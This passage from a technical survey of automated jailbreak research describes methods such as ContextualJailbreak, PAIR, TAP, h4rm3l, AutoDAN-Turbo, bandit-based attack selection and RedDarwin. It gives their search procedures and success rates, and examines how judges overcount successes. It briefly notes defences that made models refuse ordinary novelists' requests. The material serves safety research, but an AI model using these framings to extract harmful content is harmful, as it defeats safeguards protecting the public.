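The police context lowered the score almost as much as the play, although that prompt also asked for the villain's point of view. The committee is also fictional but had almost no effect. Fiction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering the score. The score measures an internal tendency, not whether the model would give a harmful answer.

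The attacker can also place the request in a conversation that is already about something else, so that answering seems to continue work already under way. An attacker who can supply earlier turns may invent the model's replies too. For example, the user and the model might have spent several messages working out why a label printer leaves a flower's name blank, so that asking for the name looks like the next step in the repair.

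### Evolving a whole conversation

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such conversations. An attacker model writes both sides of the exchange, including the replies attributed to the target, and ends with the harmful request. The program then sends the whole exchange to the target as one input.

In each round, the program selects up to two earlier conversations about the same request, favouring those with high scores but giving the others some chance. It then picks one of five mutations at random:

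- Role play gives the assistant a professional role.
- Scenario places the exchange in a narrative, which can be fictional, historical or academic.
- Expand adds background and motives.
- Troubleshooting presents the request as finding out why a process failed.
- Mechanistic presents it as explaining how a system works.

The attacker model uses the mutation, the earlier conversations and the judge's comments to write a new attempt. A small judge gives clear refusals a score of zero. A larger one grades the remaining replies from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete instructions and 5 means a guide that a novice could follow. The search stops at a 5 or after 100 attempts. Partly useful answers can score 2 or 3, so the program can build on them.

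The researchers tested 50 HarmBench requests on each of four open models. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt scored 4 or more.

| Target model | After 10 attempts | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across the four models, troubleshooting was the first mutation to bring a request to a score of 4 in 43 cases and mechanistic in 41, compared with 26 for scenario, 22 for role play and 21 for expand. Conversations resembling technical work were thus more often the first to succeed than those built around a story or a role. However, a version without the two technical mutations still reached a score of 4 on 96% of requests to gpt-oss-20B, so including them added at most two successes out of 50 there.

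To find out how much the conversation itself contributed, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent the same content in different forms. On average, the final message alone drew replies scoring 4 or more on 37.5% of requests. Sending the whole exchange as a single message raised this to 73.5%, and sending it as separate turns raised it to 97.5%. The share of replies scoring 5 rose from 9% to 29% and then to 90%.

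The researchers conclude that the structure of the conversation matters more than its content. The comparison favours separate turns, though, because the search developed the attacks in that form and did not optimise the others. The attacker model's rewording of the request also had a large effect. On gpt-oss-120B, the final message alone succeeded on 48% of requests, compared with none for the original benchmark wording.

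The team then took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B and replayed them unchanged on commercial models. The share scoring at least 4 was 90% on GPT-4o-mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two Claude models were much more resistant to these conversations, but the experiment doesn't show how they would fare against a search that adapted to their replies. All the scores came from one judge, gpt-oss-120B, which was also one of the targets, and nobody checked them by hand.

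### A library of contexts for other attacks

ContextualJailbreak learns which contexts work from the target's replies. Peng and colleagues instead looked for promising contexts in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They strengthened each feature individually while the model processed 5,000 harmful requests, and measured the change in the refusal score.

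Only a small fraction of features lowered the score much. For each of these, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a scenario based on the pattern in the texts that activated the feature most strongly. The program checked that the scenario activated the original feature and requested a new version if it didn't. This produced a library of 10 to 50 scenarios for each target model.

Few of the published examples involve fiction. The examples for Qwen3.5-9B include a bug report and a personal crisis, and those for Ministral-3-8B include a configuration list and nested web page code. For Ministral, 96 of the 100 strongest scenarios came from features associated mainly with text from the code-sharing site GitHub.

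The researchers added these libraries to six existing attacks, including DeepInception and TAP. Attacker models, where an attack used one, could draw on the scenarios when planning or revising prompts. For attacks with fixed templates, the researchers wrote the scenarios into the templates. As a control, they used scenarios that a language model made up without any information about the target's activations. The table gives the average change in success rate across the six attacks, in percentage points, on two sets of harmful requests.

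| Target model | GuidedBench, discovered | GuidedBench, made up | HarmBench, discovered | HarmBench, made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.4 | −0.6 | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.2 | +12.9 | +14.5 | +10.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +5.7 | +4.8 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

On Llama, most of the gain came from having any scenarios at all. Nearly half of the 18.2 points came from one attack, DeepInception. The discovered scenarios raised its success rate from 33% to 85%, and the made-up scenarios raised it to 81%. On Qwen, the discovered scenarios had a clearer but smaller advantage. The researchers chose the size of both kinds of library on the same requests they used for the final results, so all the gains may be slightly too high.

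Another control suggests that the internal measurements explain only part of the effect. Scenarios based on features that lowered the refusal score succeeded 72.6% of the time on average, but those based on features that raised it still succeeded 68.0% of the time. The method's clearer advantage is that it uses less compute. On Llama, it did about as well as a search that tested 512 scenarios and kept those with the most successes, but it needed 61 hours of GPU time instead of 1,061.

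Scenarios found on open models did not transfer reliably. Against GPT-5, PAIR, an attack in which an attacker model repeatedly revises a prompt, succeeded on 21.5% of requests without a scenario library. The library from Ministral raised this to 49.0%, while those from Llama and Qwen lowered it to 15.5% and 10.0%. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, all three libraries raised the success rate.

### Staying in the story as a proxy goal

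A program could check whether a reply stays in the given context the same way it could check for a persona, either with a small classifier or by using a fitting opening line as the target phrase. Neither of the new searches does this, since one scores harm and the other scores the model's internal tendency to refuse.

The goal would be easy to reach, because writing stories is an ordinary use of language models. But reaching it would be weak evidence that the story contains what the attacker wants. The gardener might keep the secret, whisper "tulip" or whisper "marigold", and the scene would work each time. This problem is worse with fiction than with a cipher, because inventing a password is a normal part of writing a story, while decoding a word wrongly is a mistake.

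One of the successes reported for DeepInception is a story by OpenAI's o1 about cutting down a stop sign. The paper calls it a detailed plan, but the team in the story uses a robotic arm with a nanotechnology-enhanced blade.

Li and colleagues describe their attack in almost the same form as the test for a proxy goal. If x is the full prompt, s the story and h the harmful content, then

p(h, s | x) = p(s | x) · p(h | s, x).

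They argue that a suitable story can make the last factor large even if the model would almost never give the harmful content when asked directly. To test this, they took harmful passages that another attack had obtained from Vicuna. Llama-2 gave these passages a higher probability after one of its own DeepInception stories than after the plain request or a persuasive version of it. But almost any text on the same subject makes a passage more predictable, so this is weak evidence that Llama-2 would write the passage itself.

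The harm scores suggest that the last factor is often small. GPT-4 graded replies from 1 to 5, and the paper's percentages appear to be the average grade divided by five, since attacks that failed completely received 20%. If so, DeepInception's 41.6% on GPT-4 is an average grade of about 2.1, and a grade of 2 means a warning or general information.

On a second set of requests, the story alone scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on five models, barely above the score for refusing every request. When an attacker model followed the story with three rounds of questions, the score rose to 42.0% on GPT-4 and 57.4% on GPT-4o, so the harmful detail came mainly in replies to the follow-up questions. Some of the low scores may reflect refusals, but the paper doesn't report how many replies stayed in the story.

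The success rates for ContextualJailbreak's replayed conversations can be roughly split into the share of replies that went along with the conversation and the share of those that gave harmful detail. If every reply that scored above zero counts as going along, the success rate is 0.95 × 0.74 on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.35 × 0.50 on Claude Opus 4.7. Harmful detail followed much more often here than DeepInception's scores would suggest, but the search had selected these conversations for producing it. A search that rewarded only staying in context would not have selected for harmful detail.

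### When the fiction is genuine

Refusing requests set in stories would stop many of these attacks, but novelists make similar requests for ordinary reasons. *SHARD* (2026), which trains a model on reworded versions of requests, includes an example of a model becoming less helpful with such a request. Someone asked Llama-3.1-8B how a character could get away with murder in a mystery novel. The comparison version listed plot devices such as red herrings and unreliable narrators, while the SHARD-trained version gave only vague advice about responsible storytelling.

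DeepInception reports a similar problem with a defence that shows the model examples of refusals before each request. The defence reduced the attack's score on GPT-4 from 41.6% to 21.2%, close to the minimum, but it also led to refusals of ordinary requests for stories. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is an attack, because an attacker can copy a novelist's question exactly and the model can't check who is asking.

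Judging the reply instead of the request would let the model write the scene and withhold only dangerous detail. This would suit many novelists, because a password in a thriller only has to sound plausible. But automated judges disagree about harm in fiction. OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, passed every DeepInception reply from GPT-4 that another automated judge had given the top harm grade. Either the two filters missed harmful content because it was part of a story, or the other judge overrated the harm.

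Historians are harder to accommodate because they can't use made-up details. A historian who asks how forgers in the 1920s aged their paper needs the true method, which is also what a forger needs.

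## Automated search across many strategies

The searches described so far each stay within one kind of attack. MetaCipher chooses among ciphers, the genetic algorithms evolve personas, and ContextualJailbreak rewrites conversations. Other programs can switch between kinds of attack, for example from a cipher to a story when the cipher fails. These programs all repeatedly propose an attack, send it to the target model, score the reply, and keep or discard the attack. They differ in what they change between attempts, from the wording of a single prompt to the code of a whole attack.

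### Wordings

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, one of the simplest versions. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge scores the reply 1 or 0. The search ends if the score is 1. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to its conversation with the attacker model, which assesses the attempt and writes another prompt. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier ones.

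A reply can be useful to the attacker model even when it scores 0. If the secret-word model answers, "It's a flower, but I can't tell you which," the attacker model can ask about flowers next time.

PAIR starts the attacker model with one of three sets of instructions, which suggest role play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. Role play is only a starting point, so an attempt fails if the target stays in character but withholds the requested information.

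Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with 30 conversations per request and up to three attempts in each, because many short searches worked better than a few long ones. On the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna-13B, 73% with Gemini Pro, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2-7B and 0% with Claude 2. Successful searches averaged between 10 and 56 queries, depending on the model. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2.

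The choice of judge matters more inside a search than in a one-off test, because a false success stops the search early. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. They chose Llama Guard, which did so for only 7%, although it missed 47% of the real successes. Flat refusals can't have been misjudged at that rate, because 90 independent attempts would then almost always include a false success, and no request to Claude 2 counted as broken. The errors probably come from replies that comply in part.

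Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. In each round of their attack, TAP, the attacker model writes several variations of every prompt kept from the previous round. An evaluator model removes the unpromising ones before they are sent to the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring prompts each round. With a limit of 10 prompts and four variations of each, a round produces up to 40 candidates.

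On a subset of AdvBench, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method reached 60% with 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with one part removed at a time. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Most of TAP's extra success therefore seems to come from trying several continuations. This fits the earlier finding that TAP's scores tend to jump straight from 1 to 10, so the program has little basis for ranking failed attempts.

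### Combinations of transformations

PAIR and TAP search for a prompt that gets a model to comply with one particular request, while *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) searches for attacks that can be applied to any request. It represents each attack as a short program that transforms text. A program can chain several steps, such as encoding the text, translating it, splitting it into pieces or placing it in a role-play. For the secret-word model, a program might rewrite any question as if a pirate were asking it and then reverse every word.

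The score of a program p is its attack success rate,

ASR(p) = average over requests x of H(x, M(p(x))),

where p(x) is the transformed request, M(p(x)) is the target's reply, and H is 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The judge sees the original request x, because a transformed request may not show what the attacker wanted.

In each round, the search picks 15 programs from its pool and shows them to a language model, which writes 20 new ones. The search then tries each new program on five requests and adds those that beat the pool's average. Doumbouya and colleagues compared three ways of picking the 15 examples: at random, by each program's own success rate, or by the success of the programs written when it was among the examples. Picking by a program's own success rate worked best on GPT-4o, where the 20 best programs averaged over 80% success by the tenth round.

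Five requests give a very rough estimate. A program that works half the time will succeed on all five about 3% of the time, so a search that tries hundreds of programs is bound to find some that score well by luck. The researchers therefore retested the best programs on 50 requests. The top scores were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama-3-70B and 74% on Llama-3-8B. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the best programs had averaged over 80% during the search, but none exceeded 44% in the retest. Luck may explain part of the drop, but Anthropic had also noticed the experiments and added filters to the researchers' account, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

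The judge was also a weak point. It agreed with the human consensus on 78% of replies, compared with 93% for individual people, and 28% of the replies it marked harmful were not harmful.

The search produced programs that used Morse code and the 13-letter shift, neither of which was among its starting examples, but it still depended heavily on human ideas. When the researchers replaced the specialised building blocks with two generic ones, the 20 best programs averaged under 70% even after 80 rounds. Programs that chained more transformations generally did better, and the best programs for one model were rarely as good on another.

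### A growing library of strategies

The building blocks in h4rm3l are fixed pieces of code. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses language models to find strategies and describe them in words. It defines a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it, so a strategy doesn't have to belong to a recognised type.

The program starts with no strategies, attacks a set of requests, and records every prompt, reply and score. It then compares pairs of attempts. If the second scored higher, a summariser model names and describes the change. Suppose a plain question to the secret-word model gets a refusal and a score of 1, and a question inside a play gets a hint about flowers and a score of 4. The summariser might write "present the question as dialogue", and the program would store this with its gain of 3.

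The program files each strategy under the reply that came before the improvement. When a later attack gets a similar reply, it looks up the strategies that helped in that situation. The size of the recorded gain determines what happens next:

- If the gain was above 5, the attacker model uses that strategy alone.
- If the best gains were between 2 and 5, it may combine several strategies.
- If none reached 2, the program tells it to avoid those strategies and think of something else.

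A strategy's description is the summariser's guess about why the score rose. Two prompts usually differ in several ways, and a judge's scores vary for reasons unrelated to the strategy. A wrong guess can stay in the library until it fails in use.

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench's 400 requests across eight models, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. A separate classifier counted the successes, so the search could not raise this score by exploiting its own judge's mistakes. The program had already practised on the same 400 requests, but its success rate fell by less than four percentage points on requests from other datasets. The replies were less useful than the success rate suggests, averaging 0.25 on StrongREJECT, which rates on a scale from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a harmful reply is.

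Liu and colleagues also added seven human-designed strategies, including the cipher from CipherChat, and the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. Like every other strategy, the cipher stayed in the library only if it raised the judge's score.

AutoDAN-Turbo has done worse in later comparisons with small budgets. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and allowed each method 10 queries per request. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 34% on AdvBench and 30% on HarmBench, while TAP reached 71% and 55%. The original AutoDAN-Turbo experiments allowed up to 150 attempts per request, which gave the program far more chances to learn from its failures.

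### Choosing among known attacks

An attacker who already has a list of attacks still has to find out which one works on a given model without using too many queries. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and every coin spent testing a poor machine could have gone into a better one.

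Suppose the program has tried three strategies ten times each on the secret-word model, and the judge has counted how many replies revealed "marigold". Before the first attempt, the program treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each strategy. Statisticians write this uniform prior as Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second, so a strategy with one success and nine failures has the distribution Beta(2, 10). Its mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, here 2/12 or about 0.17.

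| Strategy | Successes in 10 | Updated distribution | Mean | Chance of being tried next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell the reply backwards | 1 | Beta(2, 10) | 0.17 | 1% |
| Speak as a pirate | 3 | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 10% |
| Write a scene in a play | 6 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 89% |

The last column comes from Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems. The program draws one random number from each strategy's distribution and tries the strategy with the highest number. The play usually gets the highest number, but its distribution overlaps with the other two, so the program tries the pirate about one time in ten and the backward spelling about one time in a hundred.

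These detours guard against bad luck. A strategy that works 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer in ten attempts. A program that always picked the highest mean might never try that strategy again. If the program tries the pirate again and it works, the pirate's mean rises to 0.38. If it fails, the mean drops to 0.31, and the program tries it less often. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the detours become rarer.

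Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, applied several bandit methods to 70 known jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models to find out whether someone without expertise could pick a good attack from the many already published. Trying all 70 on each of their 9,036 practice requests would take over 600,000 queries per model. A bandit method instead sends each request once, with one jailbreak, and learns from the judge's yes-or-no verdict.

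On 1,239 new requests, Thompson sampling succeeded 37 percentage points more often than choosing a jailbreak at random. The gain was especially clear on models with unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20B, the jailbreak with the highest average success rate across all the models worked on only 6% of requests, while Thompson sampling found others that raised the success rate to 49%. When the attacker could try five different jailbreaks per request, the best method's average success rate across the 15 models reached 97%.

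The requests were fairly easy, since the models gave harmful answers to 44% of them without any jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks also lowered the success rate. When Shukla and colleagues kept only the ten weakest, choosing among them at random succeeded about 20% of the time, less than half as often as the plain requests. A bandit method therefore learns, in part, which attacks to avoid.

An attacker could save computation by trying every jailbreak on a small sample of about 129 requests and keeping the most successful one, but a cipher can mislead this method. In one test, the researchers looked for an unfavourable ordering of the practice requests and found one for which an octal encoding, which replaces characters with base-8 numbers, came first on Llama-3.1-70B. The encoding then worked on only 5% of the new requests, while Thompson sampling, run on the same ordering, reached 67%. This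 is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

Methods that considered the text of each request did worse than Thompson sampling, which ignored it. The researchers don't know why. They did not test commercial models at scale, but in a small trial, a policy learned on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 21% of requests to Grok. The results varied with the settings and the time of day.

JailbreakSkill uses a different bandit rule and keeps separate records for each category of harm. It begins with 16 strategies, including Base64, role play and nested stories. For each request, it tries the strategy with the highest value of

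average judge score + 0.45 × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried this strategy in the category and N is the number of attempts in that category with all strategies. The second term is a bonus for strategies with little data. In the secret-word example, all three strategies begin with a bonus of 0.26. After ten more attempts with the play, its bonus would be 0.19 and the other two would have 0.27. If a strategy fails on a request, the program moves on to another, and it stops after the first success or ten attempts.

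| Order of strategies | AdvBench success | AdvBench queries | HarmBench success | HarmBench queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% | 5.98 | 60.7% | 6.24 |
| Learned | 72.0% | 4.14 | 68.1% | 4.63 |

(The figures are averages over eight models, and an unsuccessful search counts as ten queries.)

Reordering these strategies could have improved the results only slightly. When Wen and colleagues tried all 16 on every request, at least one worked 72.6% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the best single strategy on each model and benchmark. On the average model, between seven and eleven strategies each succeeded on at least one request where all the others failed, so a weak strategy can be worth keeping.

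A bandit method can only choose from the strategies on its list, so JailbreakSkill also writes new ones. It groups the requests on which earlier attacks failed, has a language model look for patterns in the failures, and keeps any new strategy that succeeds on at least one of those requests. On five models, average success rose from 57% to 74% on AdvBench and from 55% to 68% on HarmBench, but this stage also allowed up to 20 more attempts per request. With 30 attempts, TAP reached 75% on AdvBench and about 51% on HarmBench, so the new strategies had a clear advantage only on HarmBench.

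Seven of the new strategies were tested on held-out requests from the same benchmarks. They succeeded 36% of the time on the models used to develop them, and averaged 41% and 26% on two other models.

### Scores that explain a failure

A program can use a single success rate to decide which strategy to favour, but not to work out what went wrong with it. JSB, the attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, asks its judge for several ratings at once. Its main score is the probability that the reply engages with the harmful request, multiplied by a rating of how specific the reply is. If the secret-word model's reply almost certainly engages with the request (0.9) but gives only a vague hint (0.2), the score is 0.18. A flat refusal would score close to zero.

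As with the earlier test for a proxy goal, the product of the ratings is low for an attack that gets only agreement, or only a pirate voice. JSB also uses the separate ratings to decide what to change. If the target engages and the score is improving, JSB keeps the approach and asks for more detail or a more complete answer. If the target doesn't engage, or the score stalls, JSB switches to another strategy. Its four listed strategies for getting past refusals are role play, obfuscation, an appeal to authority and splitting the request into parts.

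JSB (Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit) follows fixed rules and moves on to a strategy it hasn't tried, rather than estimating how often each strategy works, as a bandit algorithm usually does. With 10 queries per request, it averaged an 84% attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests across five small open models, compared with 73% for TAP and 59% for PAIR. Its lead over TAP was smaller on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 66% to 62%. Judges that had not guided any of the searches scored the results.

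### Rewriting the attack itself

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent change every part of an attack, including how it searches and how many messages it sends. The researchers first converted 47 published attacks into code with a common format, including CipherChat, persona modulation, DeepInception, PAIR, TAP and h4rm3l. The agent edits this code, runs it against four models, reads the full record of the run, and edits again. As of October 2026, this was one of the broadest searches of its kind.

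The agent revises a single attack, combines two attacks, or writes a new one with no assigned parent. The program keeps the result only if it beats the relevant older attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. A judge model grades every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success.

For combinations, the program has to choose the parents. A mediocre attack may contain one idea that works well elsewhere, so RedDarwin rates a parent by its offspring, using the third selection rule from h4rm3l. It draws a number for each parent from

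Beta(1 + Σ R, 1 + Σ (1 − R)),

where R is the success rate of one of its offspring and the sums run over all of them. A parent with no offspring has Beta(1, 1) and a mean of 0.5. The h4rm3l attack had two offspring in the first round, with success rates of 90.5% and 97.0%, which gives Beta(2.875, 1.125) and a mean of 0.72. It went on to be a parent of seven of the 15 combinations.

This rule had little data to work with. Each of the 15 combinations had two parents, which made 30 parent slots for 47 original attacks, so most candidates had at most one offspring. Ma and colleagues did not compare the rule with random choice. In h4rm3l's own experiment on GPT-4o, rating examples by their offspring beat random choice but was less efficient than rating them by their own success.

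The paper's best-known result comes from revising attacks one at a time, without parent selection. Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The table shows how the success rates of four of these attacks changed, as percentages of the 50 requests.

| Attack | Qwen3.7-Flash | gpt-oss-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
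| Persona modulation | 2 → 72 | 0 → 40 | 26 → 58 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 42.5 |
| DeepInception | 0 → 50 | 20 → 94 | 76 → 68 | 0 → 0 | 24 → 53 |
| ArtPrompt | 0 → 66 | 0 → 14 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 22 |
| CipherChat | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 52 → 20 | 0 → 0 | 13 → 5 |

(ArtPrompt hides words in pictures made of keyboard characters.)

These averages combine very different results for different models. None of these four attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, before or after revision. On the same model, no revised attack in the paper's role-play or encoding groups succeeded on more than 12% of requests. CipherChat, AutoDAN-Turbo and a fiction-based attack called AdversarialTales became less effective after revision, although AdversarialTales fell by only half a percentage point. However, TAP's success rate on Luna rose from 14% to 92% after revision.

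Encodings were still useful there as one part of a larger attack. Several combinations with an encoding step succeeded on at least 80% of the requests to Luna. Ma and colleagues broke the successful attacks into 364 mechanisms and found that the ones the agent reused most were not consistently part of the strongest attacks, so the way mechanisms were combined seemed to matter more than any single mechanism.

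For the same reason, the gains in the table are weak evidence about the effect of personas or stories themselves. The agent often also changed how the prompt presented the task and what form the answer should take. Those changes may account for much of the revised persona attack's success, just as the rules and scenario accounted for much of the effect of the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues took apart.

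### New requests and new models

These figures come from the same 50 requests the agent used to develop its attacks, so Ma and colleagues froze the collection and tested 11 of the best evolved attacks and the five best originals on 50 new requests. They used the four models used earlier and three new ones. The evolved attacks averaged 76.3% and the originals 38.5%. On the three new models alone, the evolved attacks averaged 64.6% and the originals 37.5%.

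Those averages come from two different sets of attacks. Only Puzzler, a guessing-game attack, appears in both its original and revised forms, and its figure rose from 27% to 70%. The test did not include persona modulation, DeepInception, ArtPrompt or CipherChat, so it does not show whether their gains carry over to new requests.

The advantage also depended on the model:

| New model | Five original attacks | Eleven evolved attacks |
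|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27% | 61% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40% | 87% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 46% | 45% |

On Gemini, the evolved attacks were no better on average than the originals. One evolved attack that had averaged a 96.5% success rate in development worked on 12% of the requests, while an unrevised attack called LASH worked on 80%. The evolution had overfitted some of the attacks to the four models used in development. An attacker with a varied collection can compensate by trying several attacks.

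In a further experiment, a coding agent could pick any attack in the collection, change it and react to the replies, with at most 10 queries per request. It succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 46 to Claude Sonnet 5 and 40 to Gemini-3.8-Flash. Sol may have been easier to attack because it belongs to the same family as Luna. In a smaller test on Gemini with 20 requests, the same agent succeeded on 25% with no collection, 50% with the 47 original attacks and 75% with the full collection. Each request is worth five percentage points, so the differences are rough, but they suggest that the original attacks are useful to adapt even when few of them work unchanged.

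The same judge guided the evolution and counted the successes. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, and one agreed with 95 and the other with 96. They counted 42 and 45 successes where the judge had counted 47, so it was slightly generous. With ten attempts per request, such a judge has several chances to count a failure as a success.

### Proxy goals and judge scores

All of these programs can use ciphers, characters or stories, but a judge decides what survives.

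| Program | What it searches over | What earns a high score | Where ciphers, personas and fiction come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Wordings | A judge's yes | Role play is one of three starting instructions |
| TAP | Branching wordings | A judge's rating | Only if the attacker model uses them |
| h4rm3l | Chains of transformations | Share of replies judged harmful | Ciphers and roles are building blocks |
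| AutoDAN-Turbo | Described strategies | A judge's rating | Researchers can add them to the library |
| Bandit selection | 70 known jailbreaks | A judge's yes | Some of the 70 use them |
| JailbreakSkill | 16 strategies, then new ones | A judge's rating | All three are among the 16 |
| JSB | Wordings and strategies | Engagement times specificity | Role play and obfuscation are on its list |
| RedDarwin | Attack code | Share of replies with the top grade | Several of the 47 original attacks use them |

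None of them rewards a reply for being in cipher, in character or part of a story, and none tunes a suffix directly towards such a reply, as GCG does with "Sure, here is". Ma and colleagues list one related system that does pursue a proxy, Claudini, also from 2026. It uses a coding agent to improve white-box algorithms that force a model to produce chosen tokens, which is the same kind of goal as GCG's. The success of the programs in the table therefore doesn't show whether a cipher or a persona would make a better target than an agreeing phrase.

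A proxy could still distinguish between failures that a judge scores the same. Suppose the attacker asks the secret-word model to spell its answer backwards, and it replies "pilut". That is "tulip" reversed, which is not the secret word, so a yes-or-no judge gives zero, as it would for a refusal. Reversing the reply would show that the model had understood the cipher and used it. The program could then keep the cipher and change the question, whereas after a refusal or a garbled reply it would have reason to change the cipher. MetaCipher already separates failures in this way for its own ciphers, using a judge model. A simple decoder could do some of this sorting with very little compute, as a secondary signal alongside the judge's score.

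## What counts as success, and how often these attacks work on 2026 models

Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. As an example, they gave the start of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), read the full replies, and found them generally vacuous or incoherent. The replies about explosives contained nothing an attacker could act on.

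Success rates from 2026 range from 0.04% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers test and what they count.

### How judges overcount

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies that four models gave to harmful requests made with 17 jailbreaks. One of the models, Dolphin, had no safety training left, so the sample included enough harmful answers. The researchers treated the median rating of each reply as correct, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and compared it with the scores of automated judges.

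| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the reply refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| PAIR's original judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |

A positive error means the judge overrated the replies. The last column compares the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the people's ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Checking replies for refusal phrases ranked the jailbreaks partly backwards, because the ones that suppressed refusals best often produced poor answers. Zhang and colleagues' search for personas had the same flaw, since it rewarded characters who joked instead of refusing.

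The HarmBench classifier was almost unbiased on average, but it counted too many successes on *AdvPrefix*'s hand-labelled replies. Attacks fail in different ways, so a judge can be accurate on one mixture of attacks and too lenient on another.

StrongREJECT's own judge is a language model that gives each reply three ratings and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

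"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are rated from 1 to 5, then rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the secret-word model answers that the word is a common garden flower. The judge might rate this 2 for specificity (0.25) and 4 for being convincing (0.75), for a score of 0.5. A pirate's joke that never mentions the word would get the lowest rating on both and score 0, the same as a refusal.

Measured success rates depend on the test requests as well as the judge. Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness can count many times. Another common set includes a request for ideas about marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 provides without any jailbreak. The StrongREJECT set has 313 distinct requests, and the major models refused all of them when asked plainly. Each has a checkable answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour.

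On this set, only two of 37 jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most were much weaker than their inventors had reported. But an attacker who used the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95.

### A strict count on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), applies a stricter standard to much newer models. The targets were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the attacker saw only their replies. The 7,826 requests covered 55 kinds of harm, from malware to bad medical advice. Franco used four types of attack:

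- Static templates: six fixed transformations from the h4rm3l library, including Base64, character ciphers, a DAN-style role play and a request for an encyclopedia article.
- One-shot persuasion: an attacker model rewrites the request once, for instance as a hypothetical or with an appeal to authority, without seeing any reply from the target.
- PAIR, with up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel conversations.
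- TAP, with a tree three levels deep.

One model scored replies during the attacks and flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then judged the flagged replies, and Franco counted a reply as a success only if at least four of the five rated it harmful.

The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged replies, depending on the campaign. The share was lowest for PAIR on Opus 4.8, where the panel confirmed 333 replies, so about 2,150 must have been flagged. Without the panel, Franco would have reported a success rate of about 49% for that campaign instead of 7.7%. PAIR could try up to 96 prompts per request, so the first judge had many chances to flag a reply wrongly.

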